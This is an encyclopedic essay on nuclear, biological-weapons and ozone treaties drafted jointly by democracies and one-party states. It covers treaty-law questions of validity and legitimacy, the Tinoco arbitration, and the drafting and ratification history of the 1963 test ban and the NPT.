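# Safety and arms treaties written jointly by democracies and one-party states

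## What it means to call a jointly written treaty illegitimate

Since the 1960s, democracies and one-party states have jointly written several of the main treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer. In a one-party state, such as the former Soviet Union or the People's Republic of China, a single party holds power, by law or in fact, and voters cannot remove it. A critic who calls one of these treaties illegitimate may mean that it is not valid law, that the other government had no right to sign it, that the other government will cheat, or that nobody should accept rules a dictatorship helped write. The last complaint, which is about authorship, can be hard to tell from the others in a heated debate.

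| Agreement | Who wrote the text | Depositary | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | United States, Britain, Soviet Union | The same three governments | Signed 5 August 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | United States and Soviet Union submitted the main drafts to a conference in Geneva | United States, Britain, Soviet Union | Signed 1 July 1968 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | United States and Soviet Union submitted the final drafts in Geneva | United States, Britain, Soviet Union | Signed 10 April 1972 |
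| Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia | None; the two sides exchange ratifications | Signed 1972 to 2010 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Governments at a United Nations conference, the Soviet Union among them | United Nations Secretary-General | Signed 16 September 1987 |
| London and Kigali amendments to the Montreal Protocol | Governments at the protocol's meetings, China among them | United Nations Secretary-General | Adopted 1990 and 2016 |

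A depositary is the government or body that keeps a treaty's original text and receives signatures and ratifications. Britain was the third depositary of both the NPT and the BWC, though Washington and Moscow did much of the drafting. The American and Soviet co-chairmen of the Geneva conference put forward an NPT draft on 24 August 1967, according to a State Department message in the National Security Archive, a collection of declassified documents. United Nations records contain their joint draft of March 1968. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs dates their separate but identical drafts of the BWC to 5 August 1971. On its BWC page, the UK government still describes Britain as co-depositary with Russia and the United States.

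China did not sign the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances in 1987 and joined only in 1991, so it makes little sense to call it an author of the original text. But it helped negotiate the 1990 and 2016 amendments.

### From draft to binding treaty

Negotiators draw up a treaty's text, and the participating states then adopt it, which settles its form and content. Under Article 9 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), every state that helped to draw up the text must consent to its adoption, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of the states present and voting are normally enough. Saying that a one-party state "wrote" a treaty can therefore imply more or less control over the text, depending on how it was negotiated. Each government can block any sentence in a two-party negotiation, but a government at a large conference may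 take part and still lose every argument it makes.

The convention defines a "negotiating State" as one that took part in both drawing up and adopting the treaty's text. "Co-author" is a slightly looser word for a state that helped to draft or negotiate the treaty.

After negotiating a treaty, states usually sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, a signature confirms the text as authentic and shows that the state is willing to proceed, but does not yet bind it to the treaty, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Before ratifying, the signatory must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state finally commits itself by ratifying. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve first, so much of the argument about a treaty takes place after the diplomats have finished. A state that had no part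 in the negotiation can accede later, which has the same legal effect as ratification and binds it to a text that other governments wrote.

States then deposit their ratifications or, in a treaty between two parties, exchange them. A depositary does mostly clerical work. It keeps the original, makes certified copies, checks that documents are in proper form and tells the other states what it has received. Article 76 of the United Nations convention requires it to act impartially. A state's role as depositary therefore doesn't prove that it wrote the treaty. But the depositaries of the NPT and the BWC also had real power, because neither treaty could enter into force until all three depositary governments had ratified it. Article IX of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* also required ratification by forty other signatories. The BWC required ratification by twenty-two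 governments in all, including the three depositaries.

### Validity, legitimacy and belief

A treaty is legally valid when states have consented to it in due form and no recognised ground of invalidity applies. A rule or institution is legitimate, in the moral sense, when its claim to be obeyed is justified. It is perceived as legitimate when people believe that claim is justified, whether or not it is. A treaty can easily have one of these properties without the others. For example, two governments might press a legally valid treaty on weaker neighbours even though it has a poor moral claim to their obedience, and the public may see a fair treaty as a sell-out. Lawyers can establish validity from documents and pollsters can measure belief, but showing that a treaty's claim to be obeyed is justified takes moral argument.

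The law is fairly clear that a state's form of government does not affect the validity of its treaties. Article 6 of the Vienna Convention reads, in full, "Every State possesses capacity to conclude treaties." Under Article 7, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers represent their states by virtue of their office, and the article sets no condition on how they came to hold it. The preamble also refers to cooperation among nations "whatever their constitutional and social systems".

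The grounds for attacking a treaty's validity form a closed list, since Article 42 excludes any challenge from outside the convention. Articles 46 to 53 cover the following:

- a manifest breach of a fundamental rule of the state's own law on who may conclude treaties
- a representative who ignored a limit on his authority of which the other negotiators had notice
- error about a fact that was essential to the state's consent
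- fraud by another negotiating state
- corruption of a representative by another negotiating state
- coercion of a representative
- coercion of the state by the unlawful threat or use of force
- conflict with a peremptory norm, that is, a rule from which international law permits no departure

None of these grounds mentions regime type. A state can use the first only against its own consent, and only by pointing to its own law, so other states cannot use it to argue that a dictatorship is unable to consent. A ruling party that has written itself into the constitution will seldom have broken that law by signing. The last ground concerns a treaty's content, so who negotiated a ban on germ weapons has no bearing on whether the ban conflicts with a peremptory norm.

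The convention entered into force on 27 January 1980 and, under Article 4, does not apply to earlier treaties such as the test ban, the NPT and the BWC. However, Article 4 preserves any rule that binds states independently of the convention, and the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* treats the basic rules as customary law, built up through long practice, that governments wanted to codify. Much the same principles therefore apply to the older treaties, though perhaps not every detail of every article.

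### The state and the government of the day

These rules distinguish between a state and whoever governs it. Ginsburg and Ulen (2007), in *Odious Debt, Odious Credit, Economic Development, and Democratization*, give the standard position that a treaty binds the state until a later government formally leaves it. Roth (2015), in *Whither Democratic Legitimism*, describes the state as a principal that holds the rights and duties, and the government as the agent that acts for it. International lawyers have traditionally identified the agent by effective control, established through the country's internal processes. Roth summarizes this default as the principle that political communities "have the right to be ruled by their own thugs".

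The Tinoco arbitration, which the United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923) reproduces in full, illustrates the principle. In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's Secretary of War, used the army to overthrow the president. He then held an election, won it by some 61,000 votes to 259, and introduced a new constitution. His government fell in September 1919. In August 1920 the restored government passed a Law of Nullities that cancelled his executive's contracts with private persons. Britain protested on behalf of the Royal Bank of Canada, which held 998,000 colones in notes from Tinoco's last months in power, and an oil company that owned a concession from 1918. The two governments referred the dispute to William H. Taft, Chief Justice of the United States.

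Costa Rica argued that Tinoco had ruled in breach of the constitution of 1871 and so could not bind the country. It added that Britain, having refused to recognise him, could not now rely on his acts. Taft rejected both arguments. He reasoned that if only a constitutional government could act for a state, no revolution could produce a new government, yet revolutions clearly do. The test was whether Tinoco had actually governed, and for two years nobody else in the country had claimed to. Twenty states had recognised him. Other states' refusals were evidence against him, but weaker evidence where they were based on how he took office and not on whether he was in control. Taft also quoted the jurist Edwin Borchard, who held that the treaties of a government like Tinoco's are generally valid obligations of the state.

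Britain still won very little. Taft found that the bank had known its money was going to Tinoco and his brother for their private use, and awarded it only Costa Rica's interest in a $100,000 mortgage on the brother's estate. The oil concession failed because one chamber of the legislature had granted tax exemptions that, under Tinoco's constitution, only the full Congress could grant. By judging the concession under that constitution rather than the one Tinoco had overthrown, Taft fully treated Tinoco's regime as a government.

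The case is a limited guide to arms treaties because it concerned contracts and banknotes, and a successor trying to escape its predecessor's promises. Nobody in it complained about a text that Tinoco had helped to write. The case record also shows that governments can choose to take a regime's origins into account. In 1907 the Central American republics had agreed by treaty not to recognise a government that took power in a coup until free elections had followed. Costa Rica had declared war on Germany but could not sign the Treaty of Versailles, because the main Allied powers would not recognise Tinoco. A state is free to refuse to negotiate with a government it considers illegitimate, but if it signs a treaty, it has no legal basis for later citing the other side's political system as a ground of invalidity.

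Some lawyers have tried to loosen the rule through the doctrine of odious debt, which covers money that a dictator borrows for his own purposes and leaves his successors to repay. Ginsburg and Ulen report that states have occasionally invoked the doctrine but have never generally accepted it. Roth finds modest exceptions to effective control in Haiti (1991–94) and Sierra Leone (1997–98), where governments of very different kinds agreed that the population had manifestly repudiated the people in power. Neither exception easily covers a party that has governed for decades without a serious rival. Philosophers disagree about whether the rule is morally defensible.

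### Five objections to one test ban

Suppose a democracy and a one-party state draft a treaty banning underground nuclear explosions. The treaty provides for seismic stations in both countries and lets other states join. The democracy's legislature is debating whether to ratify it.

The authorship objection is the claim that an agreement is illegitimate because a one-party state helped to write it. One legislator says, "A dictatorship held the pen. Free people owe no obedience to rules made in that way, even good ones." Neither better verification nor twenty years of perfect compliance would satisfy this legislator.

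An exile from the one-party state has a different grievance: "Nobody in my country chose these men, and they cannot make promises for us." This is the authorization objection, that an unelected government has no right to bind its own people by treaty. It concerns only the one-party state's consent, so it would still apply if democracies had written every word and the one-party state had only acceded. The exile disputes the principle of state consent, that a state is bound because its government agreed.

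The legislator's cheating objection is that a one-party state will break the agreement and its closed society will hide the breach: "They will set off a small device in a cavern, and no newspaper there will dare to report it." The political system matters here only as a reason to expect concealment. More seismic stations might answer the objection. The law of treaties also addresses this worry, since Article 60 of the United Nations convention entitles one party to a two-party treaty to suspend or end it if the other commits a material breach.

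The recognition objection is that signing a treaty with a regime gives standing to the regime or to its conquests. Someone whose family comes from a province that the one-party state annexed might say, "By signing next to them, we tell the world that we accept what they took." Article 74 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties offers some reassurance, because under it concluding a treaty does not in itself change diplomatic relations between the parties. But the complaint is largely about symbols, so this legal answer may not persuade many of the people who feel strongly about it.

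Finally, a diplomat from a third country might say, "Two powers that have finished their own tests now forbid everyone else to begin." This is the great-power objection, that a few powerful states wrote unequal rules for the rest. It would apply equally if the one-party state were a second democracy of the same size. Such a critic can point to the NPT. Article IX reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, and under Article VIII no amendment can pass without the votes of all the nuclear-weapon states in the treaty.

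### What counts as an authorship objection

A speaker calls a jointly written treaty illegitimate when they deny that it deserves to be obeyed or accepted and give as a reason that a one-party state helped write it. They need not use the word "illegitimate"; "I will not live under a law that the Politburo drafted" is enough. Someone who says "The Politburo drafted it, so look for loopholes" is instead warning about the treaty's contents, and would presumably be satisfied if a careful reading found no loopholes.

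When it is unclear why someone calls a jointly written treaty illegitimate, two hypothetical cases help. In the first, democracies wrote the text alone and the one-party state joined later. An objection to that state's role in writing the treaty ought to disappear, but the fear of cheating and the exile's complaint would remain. In the second, the treaty is still jointly written, but the partner is a democracy with the same military power and the same record of broken promises. If the person would still object, the partner's political system was not the reason.

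Real speeches can mix these objections. A senator may say that communists lie, that they hold half of Europe captive and that no decent country should write laws with them. The first clause is about cheating and the second is about recognition. The third could be an objection to authorship or just disgust at dealing with communists, and only the rest of the speech can show which. If the senator goes on to argue that the text has no claim on Americans because of who wrote it, the speech counts as an authorship objection, even if most of it is about inspections. A vote against ratification with no recorded reason is not evidence for any of the five objections.

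## 1963 to 1970: the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Two American diplomats, James Goodby and Thomas Pickering, wrote most of the text, although it lists the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union as the three "Original Parties". They describe drafting it in the summer of 1962 in interviews published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training. Goodby took it through five drafts with the British before the Pentagon saw it. On 27 August 1962 the American and British governments offered the Soviet delegation in Geneva a choice between this treaty and a second one that also banned underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected both. The following July the American envoy Averell Harriman took the partial ban to Moscow. Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko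 asked for a non-aggression pact, failed to get it, and then accepted the draft with what Goodby calls "very minor changes".

Goodby was describing his own work many years later, so he may overstate how little the Soviets changed. But the West had proposed its draft almost a year before Harriman's trip, so the test ban comes fairly close to a treaty that democracies wrote and a one-party state joined. The Soviet Union did gain a lasting veto over amendments, since Article II, printed in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, requires the votes of all three original parties. Still, an objection to Soviet authorship alone would have been weak, and the treaty met strong opposition anyway.

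The drafters also left out underground tests, which were the hardest to police. For years the talks had stalled over how often foreign inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviets offered three inspections, the Americans wanted seven or eight, and the Soviets would not discuss what an inspection team would be allowed to do. Because the treaty did not cover underground tests, the three governments could do without inspectors. Schwelb (1964) points out in *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and International Law* that the treaty covers the environments in which other countries can detect an explosion from outside the tester's territory.

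### Why the test ban had three depositaries

In 1963 the three governments disagreed about which other governments represented states. Washington and London did not recognise East Germany. Moscow did not recognise the Republic of China on Taiwan, and neither did London, which had recognised Beijing in 1950. All three wanted as many signatures as possible without any of them counting as recognition.

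An earlier attempt to solve this problem had failed. In July 1960, at the three-power talks in Geneva, the American delegation proposed that "any other state or authority" that met certain requirements could join a test ban. The word "authority" was meant to cover regimes that many governments refused to call states. Schwelb reports that the Soviet delegation rejected the proposal as "incorrect" and "reactionary", and asked for a treaty open to every state that took on its obligations. The Americans and British dropped "authority" in April 1961, though they still wanted some control over who could join.

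The 1963 treaty is open to "all States", as the Soviets had wanted, and names three depositary governments. A single depositary would have had to decide whether East Germany was a state, and the other parties would have had to accept its decision. With three, a regime could sign with a government that recognised it, and the other two could ignore the signature.

By the time the test ban treaty entered into force on 10 October 1963, 105 governments had signed it in addition to the original three. Eighty of them signed in all three capitals, Washington, London and Moscow. Thirteen signed only in Washington, among them the Republic of China and South Vietnam. East Germany signed only in Moscow, as did the Soviet republics of Byelorussia and Ukraine.

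In August 1963 the Soviet government sent Britain a list of the states that had signed in Moscow, including East Germany. Britain rejected that entry because it did not recognise East Germany as a sovereign state, according to *E. Germany Rejected* (1963), a Reuters report in The Press. West Germany hesitated for eleven days because it feared that signing alongside East Germany would look like acceptance of a second German state. It signed in Moscow, London and Washington on 19 August, declaring that it still refused to recognise East Germany. In Moscow its chargé d'affaires, Guenther Scholl, told his hosts, "Thank you very much indeed. I have nothing to say," instead of making the customary speech, according to The Press' *W. Germany Signs Pact* (1963).

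American officials gave similar assurances. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States did not have to accept notice of East Germany's signature, although the East German regime would commit itself to obey the treaty by signing. In a September letter to the Senate's party leaders, President Kennedy promised that the treaty did not change the status of the East German authorities.

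The lawyer Georg Schwarzenberger thought that this reasoning contradicted itself. In a lecture that Schwelb quotes, he argued that each depositary may decide for itself whether a regime is a state, but must accept the consequences. The treaty could bind East Germany only if East Germany was a state for the treaty's purposes, with rights and duties under international law. He said the Western depositaries "cannot have it both ways", and he criticized Moscow's treatment of Taiwan on the same grounds. Schwarzenberger was probably right about the logic, but the arrangement worked well enough politically for the same governments to use it again for the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention.

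### The Senate debate of 1963

The Senate approved the test ban on 24 September 1963 by 80 votes to 19. The CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a set of pages from the Congressional Record, contains part of the debate of 11 September. Vance Hartke, a Democrat from Indiana, asked J. William Fulbright, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, about several worries that voters had sent to Hartke.

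A prominent objection was that the Soviet Union would cheat. Critics claimed it had broken 50 of 52 agreements. Fulbright asked senators to look at what those agreements were. Two of the last four on the list concerned aid to Yugoslavia, including a grant of $285 million that Moscow had postponed for five years. He said there had been relatively few breaches since Stalin's death in 1953, the most serious over Berlin, and that he knew of no breach of the Antarctic Treaty or the Austrian treaty. He argued that the Soviet Union tended to keep treaties that served its interests, so the committee had asked why it wanted this one. The reasons he gave were its rough technical parity after the tests of 1961 and 1962, the fright of the Cuban missile crisis, the quarrel with China, and the need to spend more on consumer goods.

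Fulbright also had to explain the testing moratorium that the Soviet Union broke in September 1961. He called the moratorium an exchange of unilateral statements and said that breaking it was "somewhat different from a violation of a treaty". The distinction was legally fair, but it would not have reassured anyone who saw the episode as evidence that the Soviets could not be trusted, especially since he conceded that they had prepared their tests long in advance.

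Hartke told the Senate that the Soviets "have broken treaties virtually as fast as they have made them" and that it should expect them to break this one, but he voted for it anyway. He argued that if the ban lasted even a day or a week, it would keep some radioactive fallout out of the air and out of children's food, and that American laboratories would be ready to resume testing.

Other arguments had little to do with the Soviet political system. Every witness before the committee except Edward Teller, the physicist associated with the hydrogen bomb, thought that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and that the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks. Teller also worried that the treaty would endanger the use of nuclear explosions for engineering abroad, where he thought they had the most promise. Some voters feared that the treaty would stop the United States from using nuclear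 weapons in a war. Fulbright replied that it banned only tests and cited a Soviet statement to the same effect.

Hartke passed on a complaint that the treaty was the first step towards international control by the United Nations. This sounds a little like an objection to joint authorship, because the people who made it feared that outsiders would govern Americans. But the outsider they named was the United Nations, which had no role in running the treaty. Fulbright dismissed the charge as "absolutely irrelevant".

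The Senate debate only partly shows what the anti-communist right believed in 1963. Senators who opposed the treaty needed arguments that might win over colleagues, such as the risk that a test would go undetected or that the United States would have to give up a weapon. A refusal to accept any law that communists had helped to write would have persuaded few of them, and is more likely to appear in the movement's magazines, pamphlets and letters to Congress.

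### How two governments drafted the NPT

The NPT was more clearly a joint work. The United States and the Soviet Union had created its main forum, the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, by bilateral agreement in 1961. The committee had five NATO members, five Warsaw Pact members and eight non-aligned members: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). The American and Soviet representatives were its permanent co-chairmen. Robert Lambert explains in his non-proliferation chapters of the State Department's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), a formerly secret in-house history, that efforts to set up working groups failed. The committee therefore worked through full sessions, occasional informal meetings and the co-chairmen's private meetings, where most of the NPT took shape.

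The United States and the Soviet Union had both supported a 1961 Irish resolution at the United Nations calling for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but they interpreted it differently. The United States wanted to keep the option of a multilateral nuclear force, a NATO fleet with crews from several countries. The Soviet Union saw the fleet as a way for West Germany to obtain nuclear weapons. According to the Wilson Center's *If one tightens the screw to the limit*, Khrushchev was at one point ready to accept wording that would have allowed the fleet, but East German and Polish objections stopped him. In 1966 President Johnson gave way and agreed that the United States would promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", while American weapons could stay on allied territory under American control.

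The co-chairmen presented a draft on 24 August 1967. The American delegation preferred a joint document, but the Soviets declined, so each side submitted the same text separately. Lambert links the Soviet delay that summer to the June war in the Middle East, after which Moscow found it embarrassing to present a treaty with the Americans.

The draft treaty's article on safeguards (the inspections and accounting that stop civilian nuclear material from going into bombs) contained only a heading. The draft also did not name depositaries or specify how many ratifications would bring the treaty into force. The U.S. Department of State explained in its *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) that the co-chairmen had not yet found a safeguards formula they expected every supporter of the treaty to accept.

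The main difficulty was Euratom, the nuclear agency of France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries, which already inspected its members. The Soviet Union wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to do the inspecting, because it distrusted a system in which American allies checked one another. On 26 August William Foster, the American co-chairman, pointed out to his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, that Euratom legally owned all the fissionable material for peaceful use in its member countries. Some plants needed Euratom's consent to admit even their own country's officials. If the Soviets wanted inspectors to reach this material, the IAEA would need an agreement with Euratom.

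Two Americans and two Soviets then worked informally on the wording, and on 1 September Roshchin offered a compromise. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1967), he had not yet shown it to his government but promised to recommend it. Under his text, countries could make safeguards agreements with the IAEA "individually or together with other States". This allowed Euratom to negotiate for its members without being named in the treaty. The draft limited inspections to checking compliance and gave governments about two years to conclude their agreements.

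The United States' allies found more fault with the Soviet proposal than the United States did. In the next volume of the history, released by the U.S. Department of State (2018), Lambert describes a NATO meeting on 13 September at which the West German ambassador called the proposal discriminatory because it would subject only non-nuclear countries to inspections. Italy wanted five years for the transition, and the Netherlands asked for a written understanding about Euratom. Canada, believing the Soviets would never admit inspectors, was ready to drop its complaint about discrimination if the United States and Britain publicly agreed to open their own civilian plants to inspection.

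The Americans offered a new version on 2 November, and in January 1968 Roshchin concluded that it was their best offer. He accepted it on condition that the American delegation state publicly that any agreement must enable the IAEA itself to give assurance that nobody was diverting material. Moscow gave its final approval on the morning of 18 January, and at three o'clock that afternoon the two delegations submitted identical texts that now included a full safeguards article. They presented a revised version as a joint draft on 11 March.

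The committee never endorsed the treaty. Roshchin had told Foster the previous August that it could not do so without unanimity. An American draft of the committee's report included the treaty in the body, for the committee to transmit to the General Assembly. This draft is preserved in Soviet Politburo papers as the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's *Draft of the Report of the Committee of 18 Nations* (1968). Other delegations opposed including the treaty in the body, and the co-chairmen had to settle for making it the first annex.

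### What other governments changed

The August 1967 draft already included ideas from other countries. According to the American memorandum, the idea of an article on peaceful nuclear energy came from the treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone, and the form of the preamble's passage on the arms race came from a proposal by the eight non-aligned members. Governments then proposed dozens of amendments. Most failed, but the co-chairmen adopted several substantive ones.

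| Who asked for it | What changed | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | New or stronger articles on sharing civilian nuclear technology, on peaceful nuclear explosions, on disarmament talks and on regional nuclear-free zones | January 1968 |
| Romania and Brazil | An amendment to the treaty binds only the states that ratify it | January 1968 |
| Italy, among others | The treaty no longer lasts indefinitely; a conference after 25 years decides on its extension | January 1968 |
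| Sweden | Firmer wording on nuclear disarmament, a reference in the preamble to a complete test ban, and further review conferences if a majority asks for them | March 1968 |
| Britain | Review conferences also examine whether states are realising the aims set out in the preamble | March 1968 |

The disarmament article matters most for the treaty's later history. In August 1967 the nuclear powers offered only a declaration of intent in the preamble. Mexico proposed a binding duty to negotiate in good faith on a list of measures, including an end to all tests and the elimination of stockpiles. The co-chairmen rejected the list but accepted a duty to negotiate. Sweden then persuaded them to add that the arms race should end "at an early date" and to mention nuclear disarmament specifically.

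The American and Soviet co-chairmen refused several requests that would have reduced their own control. Mexico suggested two nuclear and two non-nuclear depositaries. The Soviet delegation considered adding non-nuclear depositaries to the three nuclear ones, partly so that the whole group could prepare the review conferences, but the Americans preferred another arrangement. The treaty signed in July 1968 named only Washington, London and Moscow as depositaries. When the Soviets proposed that the nuclear powers should have a veto over calling further review conferences, an American negotiator warned that other countries would see it as "giving with one hand and taking away with the other". The co-chairmen instead let a majority decide whether to call them.

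Many countries wanted a guarantee that giving up the bomb would not leave them defenceless. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had proposed a promise never to use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear state that had none on its territory. Washington refused because this would have excluded West Germany, where American weapons were based. The Soviets would not accept the American alternative either. In February 1968 a Soviet diplomat asked how the Americans would feel about promising not to use nuclear weapons on Cuba if Soviet ones were stationed there. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain eventually dropped the idea of such a promise and offered a Security Council resolution promising help to victims of nuclear attack. The Swedish representative remarked that this was a small result for so much effort.

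### India, Brazil and Romania on unequal terms

The most common complaint about the NPT was that countries with nuclear weapons could keep them while everyone else had to promise not to build any. India raised this complaint early and maintained that position. Its ambassador in Geneva, V. C. Trivedi, argued that every party should promise not to manufacture nuclear weapons and should accept inspections. He objected that the treaty allowed one nuclear power to help another and permitted nuclear weapons on foreign soil. He also wanted the nuclear powers to commit themselves to "meaningful measures of disarmament". By November 1967 an Indian diplomat had told the Americans that his country would not sign.

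India was a democracy and Brazil was under military rule, but they objected to the treaty on much the same grounds. A week after the August draft appeared, the Brazilian ambassador called it "one-sided" and "discriminatory". Brazil wanted the right to develop nuclear explosives for digging canals and similar projects. American officials answered that nobody could tell such a device from a bomb. Rusk told the Brazilian foreign minister, José de Magalhães Pinto, that an explosive able to move a mountain could also remove a city. Magalhães Pinto had told a conference in New Delhi that the superpowers had a monopolistic policy that denied developing countries a technology of their own.

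In April 1968 Brazil circulated a memorandum against what it called the "Soviet-American draft". It said the draft did nothing to stop the nuclear powers from adding to their stockpiles, placed unequal duties on nuclear and non-nuclear countries, and contained no real commitment to disarm. It also said the draft made no provision for universal membership and ignored rights that Latin American countries had under their own treaty. The United States replied that Brazil had overlooked other countries' contributions, and counted nine major changes since August. Brazil objected to the treaty's authorship because two superpowers had written it, and would have objected in the same way to a text by the United States and a democratic Russia.

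Romania objected to the treaty from within the Soviet bloc. In March 1967 its leaders Nicolae Ceaușescu and Ion Gheorghe Maurer spent two days in Moscow arguing about it with Leonid Brezhnev and Kosygin. (The co-chairmen did not table their draft until August, though the Wilson Center says they had done so two months before these talks.) Ceaușescu wanted commitments to disarm and a promise not to use nuclear weapons against countries without them. Without these, he said, the treaty would "put a wolf in charge of guarding the sheep". He had American imperialism in mind, but Brezhnev objected that the Romanians were lumping Moscow together with Washington. Maurer complained that socialist countries would be conceding an unequal position, and said that without a treaty "at least our hands will not be tied". In response, Brezhnev asked whether Romania intended to build a bomb.

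Ceaușescu also warned that if France and China stayed out, signing would cause "great bewilderment" among communists around the world. Kosygin replied that the treaty's opponents included Barry Goldwater, Richard Nixon and the right in France, Britain, Italy and Japan, and took this as a sign of its value. Romania was the only communist member of the Geneva committee that refused to support the draft, and at a Warsaw Pact meeting in Sofia in March 1968 the other members failed to persuade it.

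### West Germany's fear of Soviet leverage

West German conservatives criticized the Non-Proliferation Treaty in stronger language than almost anyone else. Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger spoke of "atomic complicity" between the superpowers. Konrad Adenauer, who had been chancellor until 1963, called the treaty the Morgenthau Plan squared, after an American wartime proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, compared it to the Treaty of Versailles and had written to Kiesinger that he would leave the cabinet if West Germany signed. Adenauer and Strauss were both comparing the treaty to terms for a defeated Germany set by the victors, and the chief victors at Versailles were democracies.

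Members of Kiesinger's party also feared that the treaty would let the Soviet Union interfere in West Germany's internal affairs and obstruct European unification. Officials in Bonn noticed that the Soviets read the first two articles more broadly than the Americans did, and expected Moscow to use this reading to pressure NATO. Brezhnev had in fact told the Romanians that the treaty was "mainly directed against" West Germany and the NATO countries, and that it might help to break up the alliance.

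The Germans expected the Soviets to exploit the treaty rather than break it, so this was not quite a fear of cheating. It also did not depend on who had drafted the text, since the Soviet Union could have read the articles in the same hostile way if it had only joined later. So the Americans offered NATO governments their own interpretation of the disputed articles, and Rusk told one German politician that there would be no treaty if Moscow rejected that interpretation. After the March draft, Strauss stopped threatening to break up the coalition. West Germany signed in November 1969, under Willy Brandt.

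West Germany still objected as strongly as it had in 1963 to anything that might imply recognition of East Germany. In April 1968 it asked the United States to declare that joining the NPT would not entitle East Germany to enter the IAEA or attend review conferences. East Germany had offered to accept inspections in return for IAEA membership, but West Germany said it would rather have no inspections there. The United States agreed to the declaration and was willing to accept an indefinite delay in inspecting East Germany. Both Western governments thus gave denying recognition to a one-party state priority over detecting whether it cheated.

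Other American allies worried mainly about what they would give up. Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, was reluctant to renounce the "nuclear option" for 25 years and doubted whether he could rely on the United States in a crisis. His officials questioned American experts closely about how near a country could come to a bomb without violating the treaty. They learned that a country could enrich uranium and stockpile fissionable material under safeguards, but could not build a prototype.

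### France and China refuse to take part

France had a seat on the Geneva committee but never used it. Robert Martin, a colleague of Goodby and Pickering, recalls that the French nameplate moved around the table as the chairmanship rotated, with nobody sitting behind it. President de Gaulle regarded the committee as a propaganda exercise. France objected to the superpowers' monopoly on the negotiations, and de Gaulle wanted direct talks among the five nuclear powers, which included Britain and China. According to Gromyko, senior French officials privately welcomed a treaty that would keep West Germany from building a bomb. France refused to sign the treaty but told the United Nations in 1968 that it would behave as though it had.

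The People's Republic of China did not belong to the United Nations, and nobody had invited it to join the committee. In July 1963 it denounced the test ban as a fraud that protected the three signatories' nuclear monopoly. The Soviet government replied that under the treaty it could still test underground, build up its stockpile and use the weapons against an aggressor. In defending itself against the charge of weakness, it conceded much of what China disliked about the treaty. China was then preparing its first bomb, which it exploded in October 1964.

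The Chinese government called the NPT draft of August 1967 a "hoax" and an example of American-Soviet "collusion". In January 1968 it said the superpowers wanted to deny other countries the right to develop nuclear weapons and put those countries under a "nuclear umbrella". When the three depositary governments proposed their security guarantee in March, it saw the proposal as a further step towards an alliance against China and communism.

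Part of this is the usual great-power objection. But the talk of collusion also resembles the authorship objection in reverse, with communists condemning a text because another communist government wrote it with the capitalists. Beijing did not clearly separate the two objections. It had other reasons to dislike the treaty, which froze the number of nuclear powers and drew its chief rival closer to the United States. It also had little interest in joining the negotiations. In 1966 Washington offered, through the two countries' ambassadors in Warsaw, to join a group exploring a world disarmament conference that would include China. China refused, citing the war in Vietnam.

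### The UN vote, Czechoslovakia and the Senate

On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Brazil, India and France were among those abstaining. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. Three of those four were one-party states, so the fact that another one-party state had helped write the treaty did not win them over. The vote shows broad support among governments, but many of the 95 were undemocratic, and some supported the treaty despite disliking its terms. Australia had announced that it would vote for the resolution without committing itself to sign the treaty.

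The treaty opened for signature on 1 July in Washington, London and Moscow. Johnson sent it to the Senate that month and hoped for a quick vote. On the night of 20 August, Soviet and other Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia to crush a reforming communist government. The Foreign Relations Committee still approved the treaty in September, but the full Senate did not vote before the November election. Nixon, by then the Republican candidate for president, said he supported the treaty but opposed ratifying it so soon after the invasion. In February 1969, as president, he asked the Senate to proceed, and on 13 March it consented by 83 votes to 15.

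Those who wanted to wait were chiefly objecting to the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. Approving a treaty with Moscow within weeks of the invasion would have looked like indifference, a concern close to the recognition objection. The invasion also gave people a new reason to doubt Soviet promises. But the treaty's text and the governments that wrote it were the same in March as in September, and Soviet troops were still in Czechoslovakia. A senator who thought a one-party state should not write rules for Americans would have had just as much reason to vote no in March.

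### From entry into force to the later reviews

The NPT entered into force on 5 March 1970. China acceded in March 1992 and France that August. Both had exploded a bomb before 1967, so they joined as nuclear-weapon states and did not have to give up their arsenals or accept the inspections that the treaty requires of other members. Joining gave China a share in privileges it had once condemned, and it may also have had other motives, such as repairing its reputation after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. The treaty it accepted was still the unamended text that the United States and the Soviet Union had drafted, so any objection China had to their authorship was no longer enough to keep it out.

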